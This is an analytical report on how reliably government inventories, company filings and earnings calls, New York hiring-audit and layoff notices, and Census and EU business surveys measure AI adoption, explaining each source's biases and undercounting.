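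The same system could plausibly fall on either side of that line. One of the technology department's follow-up questions was whether staff used the output for an immediate decision or as part of a longer review. The state included both the fraud tool and COMPAS, but by that test it could have left out either one, since the employment department calls the fraud tool's output one of many factors and staff can override COMPAS's recommendations. The technology department also notes that the six areas of life named in the law, such as housing and health care, do not cover taxes. They leave out unemployment insurance and cannabis licences too, yet agencies reported systems for both. A tax office that read the law more narrowly than those agencies did could report nothing.

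Six agencies used the definition to withdraw entries for seven systems. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. The transportation department had listed two tools for traffic research that make no decisions about individuals. The state's stem cell agency had listed cybersecurity software, and a science museum had listed a camera system whose automated features were switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system called Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling on the ground that it involves only compilations of data, which is harder to judge from outside. The California Department of Technology agreed with all the withdrawals, but under the state's rules each agency decides what to report.

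Agencies first flagged 15 systems in the second survey, and eight stayed on the list after follow-up meetings. So officials also reported too much when they were unsure. The cleaned list is better evidence about the systems it contains, but it can't be used to estimate a growth rate, because the increase from zero to six mostly reflects a change in what agencies reported.

California's inventory does not list all the AI the state uses. The law does not apply to the courts, the legislature or the University of California. It also leaves out general tools, such as Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees. Johnson writes that 67 departments gave input during Poppy's pilot and that the state planned to make it available to all staff in July 2026.

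### Why public bodies leave systems out

Officials mostly left systems out of the inventories because nobody had asked them, they thought the rules did not apply, or they didn't know they were using AI. The audits found little deliberate concealment.

Staff cuts are the most recent cause of inaccurate inventories. The team that maintains the IRS inventory lost more than three quarters of its staff, including contractors, in early 2025. It suspended its quality reviews and began to accept entries with little more than a name and a contact. Cuts can also leave inactive projects on a list. GAO reports that people who worked on AI left at such short notice that their colleagues could have trouble telling which projects were still active. The IRS technology chief's AI team, for example, had to pause or suspend support for 10 of its 11 projects. But the cuts can't explain older omissions, such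 as the SBA's fraud tool and the 43 uses missing from the first IRS list, which date from years when staffing was not the problem.

Unclear rules explain more of the omissions. IRS officials called the definition of AI a moving target, and federal guidance told agencies to include all regression models, a standard statistical method, in 2023 but not in 2024. An agency with many such models could have shortened its list in 2024 without switching anything off. The criminal investigators said the 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools. In its own requests for entries, the IRS never mentioned that contractors' AI or law enforcement tools counted, so the officials in charge of the missing systems knew about the inventory but did not think it applied to them.

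Inventories are likely to keep missing some AI supplied by contractors even when the rules are clear. Government contracts usually specify the result an agency wants rather than the technology, so searching their text for "AI" would find some systems but can miss others, such as ID.me's. The IRS has contract-management software, listed in its AI inventory, that can use AI to search the full text of its contracts. As of May 2025, its procurement officials had no plans to use the software to look for other AI.

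Secrecy affects some agencies' public lists far more than others. The IRS withholds about half of its list from the public, whereas the Department of Homeland Security published all 21 of its entries in 2022. The criminal investigators told GAO that they may also have kept uses off the internal inventory to avoid revealing information outside law enforcement. The auditors replied that the investigators could enter such uses in general terms and keep a separate, more detailed list. A ranking of agencies by public entries will therefore place those with sensitive work too low.

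The Department of Defense, the largest secret user, gives some figures to auditors. Its officials said it had reported 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on how the department manages AI responsibly. Adding them would raise the federal total by about 10%. But 378 is fewer than HHS listed, even though the Department of Defense says 1.5 million of its people use AI tools. Either its count is far from complete or each of its entries covers much more use, so the number is weak evidence of how much AI the military uses.

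Finally, agencies face few consequences for leaving a system out. The SBA missed four annual inventories, and GAO responded with one recommendation, which it has no power to enforce. A bill in Congress, the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would order the agency to carry it out. After its first survey, California planned "Executive level outreach" to the six bodies that hadn't replied. Listing a system can create work, because agencies must follow OMB's risk-management practices for high-impact federal uses. An official who is unsure whether a tool counts therefore has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

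### How fuller lists distort growth

Defenders of the inventories can fairly argue that audits improve them. The IRS began adding ID.me's systems after GAO asked for them, and its criminal investigators promised seven more entries. The IRS also accepted all eight recommendations in its audit and has since clarified its policy on contractors and sensitive uses. The SBA published its first inventory while GAO was auditing the agency.

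Improvement has been slow, though. In 2023 GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. Most of those recommendations were still open in mid-2024, according to updates on the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Department of Homeland Security had submitted a newer list by then, but the auditors found that it still had gaps. In February 2026 GAO was satisfied that the department's latest list had the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. That finding concerns the details in the entries and does not show that every system is on the list.

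Improving a list makes it better for estimating the level of AI use, but it distorts estimates of growth because old systems appear as new entries. At the IRS, 43 of the 116 entries added between the first list and June 2025 (37%) were for uses that already existed. Lists can also shrink when AI use does not. In 2023, GAO objected to research entries, which gave agencies a reason to shorten their lists. OMB later decided to admit more research, which gave them a reason to lengthen the lists again.

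Auditors also quote growth rates from these lists. GAO opens its report on the SBA by stating that federal use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024 and that selected agencies' use of generative AI rose about ninefold. The second figure, from GAO's review of generative AI, is more reliable because the tools were new, but in both cases GAO treats a change in the number of entries as a change in use.

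Some of the next increase in inventory entries is already predictable. GAO has asked the IRS to review its existing contracts for AI, and the IRS has agreed. OMB has also told agencies to make vendors disclose their use of AI where appropriate, under rules that took effect in late 2025. If agencies follow through, the inventories will add systems that contractors have been running for years. Forecasters should therefore check when the systems started before treating a jump in contracted AI as a wave of purchases.

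OMB requires agencies to give an operational date for systems in use, so a forecaster can take the latest inventory and count how many of its systems were already running in each earlier year, instead of comparing the length of one year's inventory with the next. A system that an agency lists late then counts from the year it started. But a system drops off the inventory a year after an agency retires it, so this method undercounts systems in the early years and makes growth look somewhat too fast. It also relies on the dates being right, and the SBA gave 2025 operational dates to seven systems that weren't yet in operation.

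## What companies disclose about their use of AI

Company managers often benefit from talking about AI to investors, whereas officials gain little from adding an AI system to a government inventory. But managers can lose by reporting on a state form that AI led to layoffs. The same company can therefore look like a keen adopter on a call with analysts and a non-adopter in a legally required notice.

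### What companies must tell investors

Publicly traded US companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The report must describe the company's business, its main risks and the reasons its results changed. It must include facts that are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. The rules for filings from 2023 to 2025 had no separate item for AI. Companies did not have to report how many AI systems they had, how many staff used them or how much of their research budget went to AI. An insurer could run every claim through an AI model without mentioning it if the model made no important difference to its finances.

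On an earnings call, usually held every quarter, executives present the company's results and answer questions from stock analysts. No law requires these calls. Executives who lie on one can face fraud charges, but US courts generally don't punish vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, such as "AI is transforming how we serve customers." A regulator can check a claim that AI answers 60% of customer calls, so an executive who is unsure of the number has good reason to leave it out.

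### Mentions of AI in the S&P 500

Researchers have mostly counted mentions of AI by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, by the business research group The Conference Board, found that 83% of them disclosed AI as a risk as of December 2025, up from 12% in 2023. An earlier edition, which covered filings available by mid-August 2025, gave 72%, and Fortune (2025) reported The Conference Board's figure for 2024 as 58%.

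The financial data company FactSet searches earnings call transcripts for the term "AI". Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, found it in 337 calls between mid-March and mid-June 2026, compared with a five-year average of 164. Butters (2025), in an earlier note with the same title, found it in 306 calls in the autumn.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
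| Companies disclosing AI as a risk | 2023 | 12% |
| | 2024 | 58% |
| | 2025, filings to August 15 | 72% |
| | As of December 2025 | 83% |
| Earnings calls containing "AI" | September 15 to December 4, 2025 | 306 |
| | March 15 to June 11, 2026 | 337 |

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk grew almost sevenfold in two years, from 12% in 2023, but their use of AI can't have grown that much. The Conference Board defines AI broadly enough to include robotics, automation and machine learning. Large banks, retailers and manufacturers had used these for years, so the share of the S&P 500 using AI in 2023 must have been far above 12%. Most of the increase therefore reflects more disclosure rather than more use.

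A company can also list AI as a risk without using it. It may worry that a competitor will use AI to undercut it, that criminals will use AI to attack its computers, or that a supplier's chatbot will leak its data. Fortune found competitive threats among the AI risks in the filings.

The law encourages companies to list more risks than they need to. Under a 1995 statute, companies that make forecasts get some protection from shareholder lawsuits if they attach meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A paragraph about AI is easy to add, and leaving it out could help a plaintiff after a bad quarter. Company lawyers also read competitors' filings, so warnings tend to spread from one company to others.

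Such a warning is weak evidence that a company has AI in operation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the companies in a group have AI in operation, and that 95% of those companies and 60% of the others list AI as a risk. Learning that a company lists the risk then raises the chance that it has AI in operation from 50% to only 61%. A statement that companies without AI rarely make is much stronger evidence. If 20% of the companies with AI in operation publish a measured saving from a named system, and only 2% of the others do, such a statement raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

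The Conference Board found that 83% of companies disclosed AI as a risk, but fewer than 3% disclosed AI expertise among their directors. The second disclosure is harder to make because it requires a director with some claim to that expertise. The 3% figure is not an estimate of adoption either, since a company can use AI extensively without a specialist on its board.

FactSet counts earnings calls in which the word "AI" appears, so its total includes calls where an analyst asks about AI and the chief executive doesn't answer. It also includes calls by companies that sell chips, buildings or electricity to the AI industry, whether or not they use AI themselves. The 2026 count covers a period eight days longer than the autumn count, though that probably explains little of the 10% rise.

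The calls may still be useful for ranking sectors. For the fourth quarter of 2025, FactSet found that AI was mentioned in 94% of calls by information technology companies, 91% by financial companies and 89% by communication services companies. Information and finance also rank near the top of the Census business survey. The order within this leading group means little, however. The technology and financial sectors each had 67 calls that mentioned AI, and their percentages differ only because about three more financial companies in the index held calls.

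Few companies put a number on what AI does for them. *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls*, an unsigned web report, is subtitled "Everyone Talks About AI, Almost Nobody Quantifies It". It cites an analysis by the Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker, who found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but found median productivity gains of around 30% in customer support and software development among companies that had measured them. Companies are more likely to measure and announce a project that went well, so the typical gain is probably smaller than 30%.

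FactSet found that shares in companies that mentioned AI on their fourth-quarter earnings calls rose by an average of 1.5% between the end of 2025 and March 10, 2026, while shares in the other companies rose 5.6%. Mentions still reached a record the following quarter. The comparison is crude, because nearly all technology companies mention AI and a bad few weeks for technology shares would produce the same result. But it suggests that mentioning AI has become routine, and that managers no longer need to hope for a quick rise in their share price to do it.

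Economists often measure a company's AI investment by what it spends money on rather than what it writes. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used résumés and job postings to estimate how many AI-skilled workers US firms employed during the 2010s. Firms that added more of these workers grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by creating new products. The study did not test whether companies with more AI-skilled workers also talked more about AI, but a forecaster could use the same data to do so. Hiring data are a weaker measure now than in the 2010s, because a company can buy access to a leading model without employing an AI specialist. A company that talks about AI but doesn't hire for it may be exaggerating, or it may be using AI bought from another company.

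### AI washing in two securities cases

In March 2024 the SEC announced its first settlements over AI washing, including one with Delphia, an investment adviser. Between 2019 and 2023 Delphia told clients and the public that it fed its clients' data into AI that helped choose investments. According to the SEC, it had no such capability. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

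Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company formerly listed on Nasdaq, is a more instructive case for forecasters because it did have a working product, Presto Voice, which takes spoken orders at fast-food drive-throughs. The company claimed that Presto Voice eliminated the need for staff to take orders, but the SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders that went through Presto's own version of the technology. Presto had not told investors that an earlier version relied on another company's speech recognition. Presto also settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's poor finances and its cooperation.

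A forecaster could have correctly counted the drive-throughs where Presto had installed its system and still badly overestimated how much work the AI did, and therefore how many order-takers it could replace and how quickly other restaurants would want it. Neither case shows how common AI washing is, because the SEC picks cases it can prove, usually involving specific claims, and is unlikely to investigate vague exaggeration by companies that merely use AI.

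Company figures can also be too high even when executives are honest. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) mentions that Amazon workers gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use. If a manager judges staff by how often they open a tool, some will open it without needing it, and the company may report the inflated total to investors in good faith.

### Missing notices under New York City's hiring law

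Companies have an incentive to understate their use of AI when a law makes them disclose something that could embarrass them. New York City's Local Law 144, which was enacted in 2021 and took effect in 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

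In principle, New York City's Local Law 144 should give forecasters a public record of which employers use AI in hiring. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents as an ordinary job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

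Those figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer that uses no such tool has nothing to post, and one that does decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

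An employer that uses résumé-scoring software to interview only the highest-scoring applicants must publish an audit. An employer that shows recruiters the same software's scores as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such software, uses it in a way the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

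The study therefore gives only a minimum count of 18 employers, out of 391, that had evidently used a covered tool. If 10% of the 391 used one, the reporting rate was 46%, and if half did, it was 9%. The posted audits don't help a forecaster judge which level of use is more likely.

The audits that employers did post may also be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. Regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools pass this test, but employers with bad results had the strongest reason to decide that the law did not cover them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide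 how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 potential cases. The law firm DLA Piper's article *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews.

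The auditors called their 17 cases "potential" because a website does not show how an employer uses its software. Wright and colleagues could not count violations for the same reason. But the auditors did show that a city official and a state auditor can look at similar evidence and reach very different totals, so the number of violations the city finds depends heavily on who checks.

Complaints from applicants can't make up for missing disclosures. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a blog that reposted the Comptroller's newsletter, reports that the city department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, and that applicants often don't know AI is screening them. An employer that posts nothing is therefore also less likely to receive complaints.

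Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the recommendations. If the city starts to look for violations itself, more employers will probably post audits of tools they already have. As with the federal inventories, the increase would not be evidence of new adoption.

### No AI layoffs on New York State's form

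New York State's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to give at least 90 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. In March 2025, the state's Department of Labor added a question to the notice form. According to National Law Review, employers must say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, name the technology.

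Nearly a year later, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that none of them gave AI as a reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reports none, though this December article refers only to the year after the change.

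Employers have often publicly blamed AI for layoffs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted between 186,000 and 202,000 over roughly the same period. The similarity of the totals is only weak confirmation, because both are based on what employers announce and will be too high if employers exaggerate.

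The zero covers only New York for about a year, while the 208,000 covers the whole country for three and a half years, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers blamed AI for 54,694 job cuts, or 4.7% of all the cuts they announced, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). At the same rate, AI would account for about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers in the New York notices, and two or three large employers could have laid off that many.

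That none of the 162 employers reported an AI layoff is therefore surprising only if such layoffs were widespread among employers. If 5% of employers that file notices had an AI layoff to report and all of them were honest, the chance that none of 162 would report one is about 1 in 4,000. If only 1% had one, the chance is about 1 in 5. The zero is harder to believe, however, because the form asks only whether technology contributed to the layoffs, not whether it was the main cause.

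Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned before the form changed that employers might be reluctant to admit that AI had led to job losses. An employer gains nothing by ticking the box and gives unions, reporters and politicians something to quote. Leaving it empty carries little risk, since an official would have to prove what the managers were thinking. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed for the article, said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

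When speaking to investors, employers have an incentive to attribute layoffs to AI, because it makes them look efficient, whereas blaming falling sales makes them look weak. AI can also cause layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that even where AI is not replacing particular jobs, the money that paid for them is going to AI. A company that lays off staff to pay for data centres can truthfully cite AI as the reason, but the layoffs are not evidence that it has AI in operation.

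Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger counts such plans in its totals when companies announce them, but the companies may later cut more or fewer jobs than planned.

The monthly figures for job cuts blamed on AI vary far too much to measure AI's effects. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. The year's total then reached 142,393 in November, so employers must have blamed AI for at least 11,800 cuts that month. Companies' use of AI did not fall and rise that sharply. The figures swing because a few large announcements dominate each month and executives' preferred explanations change. A forecaster who extrapolated from May or October would have been badly wrong within a month or two.

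It's also possible that employers are relabelling ordinary cuts. Giella's and Blumenfeld's figures allow a rough comparison of the first eleven months of 2025 and 2026:

| Announced job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| By government | about 300,000 | 23,794 | −92% |
| Blamed on AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All others | about 820,000 | about 526,000 | −36% |

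The last row assumes that government bodies blamed none of their cuts on AI. Cuts blamed on AI rose by about 88,000, while companies' other cuts fell by nearly 300,000. This could have happened because companies started to blame AI for some of their ordinary cuts, or because AI layoffs really grew while the rest of the economy improved. The table can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the total number of cuts companies announced did not rise as cuts blamed on AI grew.

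Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. That is a good argument against dramatic forecasts, but it does little to show whether 208,000 is right. Spread over three and a half years, 208,000 jobs is about 0.13% of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States. National employment figures would look much the same whether the true number was zero or twice as high.

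Goldman's economists have also estimated AI's effect on jobs without relying on what companies say. As of June 2026, their model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. Companies publicly blamed AI for an average of about 16,100 cuts a month from January to July. The two figures are of the same order, but they measure different things. As Lichtenberg points out, the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. The model's figure subtracts any jobs that AI adds, and its accuracy depends on how well the economists separated AI's effect from other changes in those industries.

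The public count probably indicates the scale of job losses better than New York's figure of zero, because the model's estimate is thousands of jobs lost a month. It is still a poor guide to any particular layoff. It includes cuts for which AI was a convenient excuse and misses less visible ones, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that AI has eliminated hundreds of thousands of US jobs, but can't use the count to work out how fast that number is growing.

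### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Companies tend to overstate their use of AI in promotional statements and understate it in legally required notices. On New York's layoff form, for example, attributing layoffs to AI brings bad publicity, while leaving AI out has almost no consequences. Annual reports are an exception. The law requires companies to disclose material risks, but they over-report AI in the risk section of the 10-K because they are more likely to be sued for omitting a risk than for including one. A forecaster should therefore consider what consequences the company would face for disclosing AI use and for leaving it out.

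A promotional figure and a legal one can give a range for the true figure only if they measure the same thing. The 83% of S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk and the 4.6% of employers with a posted hiring audit don't, because the first figure covers all AI and the second covers one kind of software in one city. New York's layoff notices and employers' public statements are much more comparable, because employers give reasons for job cuts in both. A researcher could look up the notice filed by every company that publicly blamed AI for a layoff affecting New York. The share of those notices with the box ticked would directly measure how much less companies admit on the form than in public, regardless of why other employers left it blank.

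More states are about to produce such data. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, from the employment law firm Littler, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on September 30, 2026, requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. Giella writes that the law takes effect in July 2027 and requires the state to publish a quarterly summary. According to Littler, the law does not change the penalties in the state's existing layoff law. Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026.

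New York's legislature has also passed a bill that covers more than layoffs. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August its supporters were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

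California's first quarterly layoff totals could well be close to zero, as the result of its first survey of high-risk systems was. If the totals later rise, forecasters will need to check whether California has clarified what counts or begun to penalise false answers. Without such a change, a rise would be better evidence that AI was eliminating more jobs, because employers would have had no new reason to admit it.

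## How question wording changes a survey's adoption rate

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed a few words in its business survey's question about AI, and the share of US firms reporting AI use jumped by about seven percentage points. The share then took nearly eleven months to rise by another seven. The survey should be free of most of the motives that distort earnings calls and layoff notices, because the Bureau publishes only totals and keeps individual answers confidential, so a firm gets no publicity for saying it uses AI. But the answers still depend on how each firm interprets the question.

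### Who answers the Census survey

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau replaces its sample of 1.2 million businesses every year and surveys one of the sample's six panels every two weeks. Participation is voluntary. Firms get their first invitation by letter or email and later ones only by email, and the Bureau doesn't count late answers. Each firm counts once in the headline rate, whatever its size, and Allen notes that about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees.

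Two of the 24 questions are about AI. One asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks, and the other whether it expects to use AI in the next six months. The short recall period suits a survey that follows the economy almost in real time, but a firm that uses AI only to prepare its quarterly accounts can truthfully answer no most of the time.

According to Allen, 10% to 11% of firms answered "do not know" in the last four surveys of 2025. The Bureau includes these firms in the total when it calculates the adoption rate, which has the same effect as counting them as non-users. Some of them probably do use AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people who tested the questions worked in finance or accounting and knew little about their company's technical plans. Firms that answered "do not know" had 49 employees on average,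 compared with 34 for firms that used AI and 19 for firms that didn't. Leaving them out raised the rate for February 2024 from 5.4% to 6.0%. The same adjustment would raise the rate for the end of 2025 from 18% to about 20%.

Far more firms don't answer at all. The response rate was about 16% in the first months of the AI questions, including a supplement of extra AI questions in winter 2023–24, and about 10% by the second supplement two years later.

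To compensate, the Bureau gives more weight to respondents from groups that reply less often. It groups businesses by state, sector and size (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more). If few small building firms reply, for example, each one that does reply counts for more. This corrects for differences in response rates between groups but not within them. A firm with 25 employees and one with 5,000 fall into the same size group, so if the larger one is less likely to reply, the weights don't correct for it. They also don't correct for the difference if small builders who use AI are more likely to reply than small builders who don't use it.

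If the published rate is 18%, the true rate would be about 13% if firms that use AI were one and a half times as likely to respond as other firms, and about 25% if the other firms were one and a half times as likely to respond. Either is plausible. A business that does everything by email may be more likely both to answer an emailed survey and to try a chatbot, while a fast-growing company that uses many AI tools may have no time for government forms. The Bureau publishes standard errors, but these only cover chance differences between random samples. It has no direct measurement of errors from nonresponse or from firms misreading a question.

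A falling response rate can make measured adoption rise even when actual adoption is flat. In a hypothetical survey, 10% of firms use AI throughout, and users and non-users both respond at a rate of 16% at first. If the rate then falls to a little over 9% among non-users but stays at 16% among users, the overall response rate drops to 10% and measured adoption rises from 10% to 16%. Nobody has shown that response rates diverged in this way, but the published data would not reveal it if they had.

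### What "producing goods or services" meant

From September 2023 the Bureau asked "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" For surveys collected from November 17, 2025, it replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions". The examples of AI after the question (machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition) stayed the same. A plumber who writes her adverts with a chatbot could reasonably have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

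Accounts differ on what the U.S. Census Bureau meant the old wording to capture. In May 2026, Bureau statisticians wrote that the original framing was about producing goods or services rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. Bonney and colleagues had defended the old question in similar terms, accepting that it might miss incidental use and embedded AI but arguing that it reflected more direct and significant use, which they thought worth tracking. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) read the Bureau's notice of the change differently in *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of AI adoption in Europe and the United States. They think the notice suggests that the Bureau had always wanted to capture more than production, but that the expert feedback and testing it cites show the question was narrower.

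Respondents also interpreted the old question differently. The first supplement, too, asked about AI "in producing goods or services", but the application that AI-using firms ticked most often was marketing automation, at 28.4%, which few people would call part of production. So some firms took the question literally and others ignored the restriction, which means the old series measures neither production use nor all business use.

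The change grew out of the second supplement. When the U.S. Census Bureau requested to test the new questions, it planned to ask about AI use beyond production in the supplement but leave the two core questions alone. The Bureau's later *Non-Substantive Change Request*, filed with the White House budget office, describes a finished supplement that covers AI use, including generative AI, across a broad range of business functions. By November the Bureau had changed the core questions too. Keeping the old wording would have put a question about production in the same questionnaire as a list of 15 functions.

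### Why no single factor joins the two series

Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, gives the rate as 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. A government shutdown stopped data collection from October 6 to November 16, and the Bureau resumed with the new question the next day. It never asked both questions at the same time, so the jump includes about two months of real growth as well as the effect of the wording. Putting the old question to half of a panel and the new one to the other half would have separated the two. The growth was probably small, since Allen found that the rate under the old wording rose 3.9 points in the year to September, which suggests about 0.6 points in two months. The wording therefore accounts for more than six of the seven points.

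A forecaster who wants one long series might be tempted to multiply all the old figures by 1.7. That doesn't work for individual sectors. Allen found that reported adoption jumped by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services, but by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. The levels before and after follow from those numbers:

| | Old wording | New wording | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
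| All firms | 10% | 17.3% | 1.7 |
| Professional services | about 22.6% | about 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Manufacturing | about 4.7% | about 12.2% | 2.6 |

Multiplying by 1.7 would put manufacturing at about 8%, a third too low, and professional services at about 38%, five points too high. The difference between the two sectors' proportional increases is too large to be noise. Goldschlag puts the standard error of a sector's rate at one to three points in a single survey, and Allen's figures are steadier because he averages four surveys. Even if the true manufacturing rate was a point above the measured rate before the wording change and a point below it afterward, it would still have nearly doubled.

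This is probably because "producing" has a clear meaning in a factory. A manufacturer that used AI for invoices and sales letters could reasonably answer no to the old question. A consultancy sells writing and analysis, so if its staff used AI for those, it was using AI to produce its service.

The new wording also changed comparisons between sectors. AI use was 4.8 times as common in professional services as in manufacturing under the old wording and 2.7 times as common under the new, but the gap widened from about 18 to 21 percentage points. An analyst who ignored the series break could report that manufacturers were catching up, based on the ratio, or falling behind, based on the gap, although only the question had changed.

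The new wording also moved the smallest firms down the ranking. In the winter of 2023–24, Bonney and colleagues found that 5.5% of firms with one to four employees used AI, more than the 4.8% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and second only to the largest firms. They suggested that generative AI might be especially useful where a few people have to do many different jobs. Allen reports that when the Bureau broadened the question, the smallest firms fell back among the others with fewer than 20 employees. By October 2026, they ranked fifth of seven size groups in Willison's chart of the Census data, at 23.3%, compared with 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees. Part of their early lead probably came from the old wording. In a firm of three people, almost anything the owner does with AI goes into the product, while a larger firm has separate marketing and accounts departments whose AI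 use the old question left out.

### What a European survey would find in America

Each year, national statistical offices in Europe ask firms with at least ten employees about their use of AI. They give each firm a list of technologies, rather than one general question, and ask it to tick any it uses: analysing text, recognising speech, generating language or code, recognising images, machine learning for data analysis, automating workflows, machines that move autonomously and, since 2025, generating pictures, video or sound. Firms that tick at least one then say which business functions they use AI for. In 2025 the survey went to 157,000 firms.

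Bick and colleagues report that 20% of EU firms used at least one of these AI technologies in early 2025, but only 4% used AI for production. According to the St. Louis Fed, 35% of European firms that use AI use it for marketing or sales, 31% for organising business processes and 23% for accounting, compared with 21% for production.

In Europe, countries where many firms use AI for production also tend to have many firms that use it for any purpose. Bick and colleagues used that relationship to estimate how many US firms would have reported using AI in early 2025 if asked a broad question. They estimated 34%, based on the 7% that reported using AI to produce goods or services. When the Bureau itself asked a broad question in November, 17% of firms reported using AI.

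| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for production, early 2025 | 7% | 4% |
| AI used for any purpose, as each survey measured it | 17% (November 2025) | 20% (early 2025) |
| AI used for any purpose, US figure projected from Europe | 34% | 20% |

The United States is well ahead of Europe, slightly behind it, or far ahead, depending on the row. The shortfall is also larger than it looks, because the 34% projection is for early 2025. The St. Louis Fed calculates that the 10% of US firms using AI for production by October would imply 45.4% using it for any purpose, about two and a half times the share measured with the new question a few weeks later.

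The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but Bick and colleagues found similar gaps after they removed those firms from the US data too.

Who answers the survey matters more, though it can't explain the whole gap. The European survey is addressed to the manager responsible for IT, while the Census Bureau names no particular respondent. But even if every US firm that answered "do not know" in late 2025 were using AI, the rate would rise only to about 28%. For it to reach 34%, many respondents who answered "no" would also have to be wrong without realising it.

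Bick and colleagues also suggest that listing specific technologies raises reported adoption. A firm may not think of its dictation software as AI until it sees speech recognition on a list. They cite the first US supplement, which listed AI applications in detail and found higher adoption than the core question. But the supplement also asked about the last six months instead of the last two weeks, so the longer period could explain some or all of the difference.

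Bonney and colleagues describe two older American surveys that allow another rough comparison. In 2018 the Census Bureau asked firms about five technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, without mentioning AI, and just under 6% said they used at least one. A year later it asked directly about AI, with a definition, and 3.2% said they used it. Applying the same ratio to the 17% figure for November 2025 would give about 30%. Listing technologies can catch firms that a question about "AI" misses, but it can also count firms that don't use AI, since some of the voice recognition and automated vehicles reported in 2018 may not have involved it.

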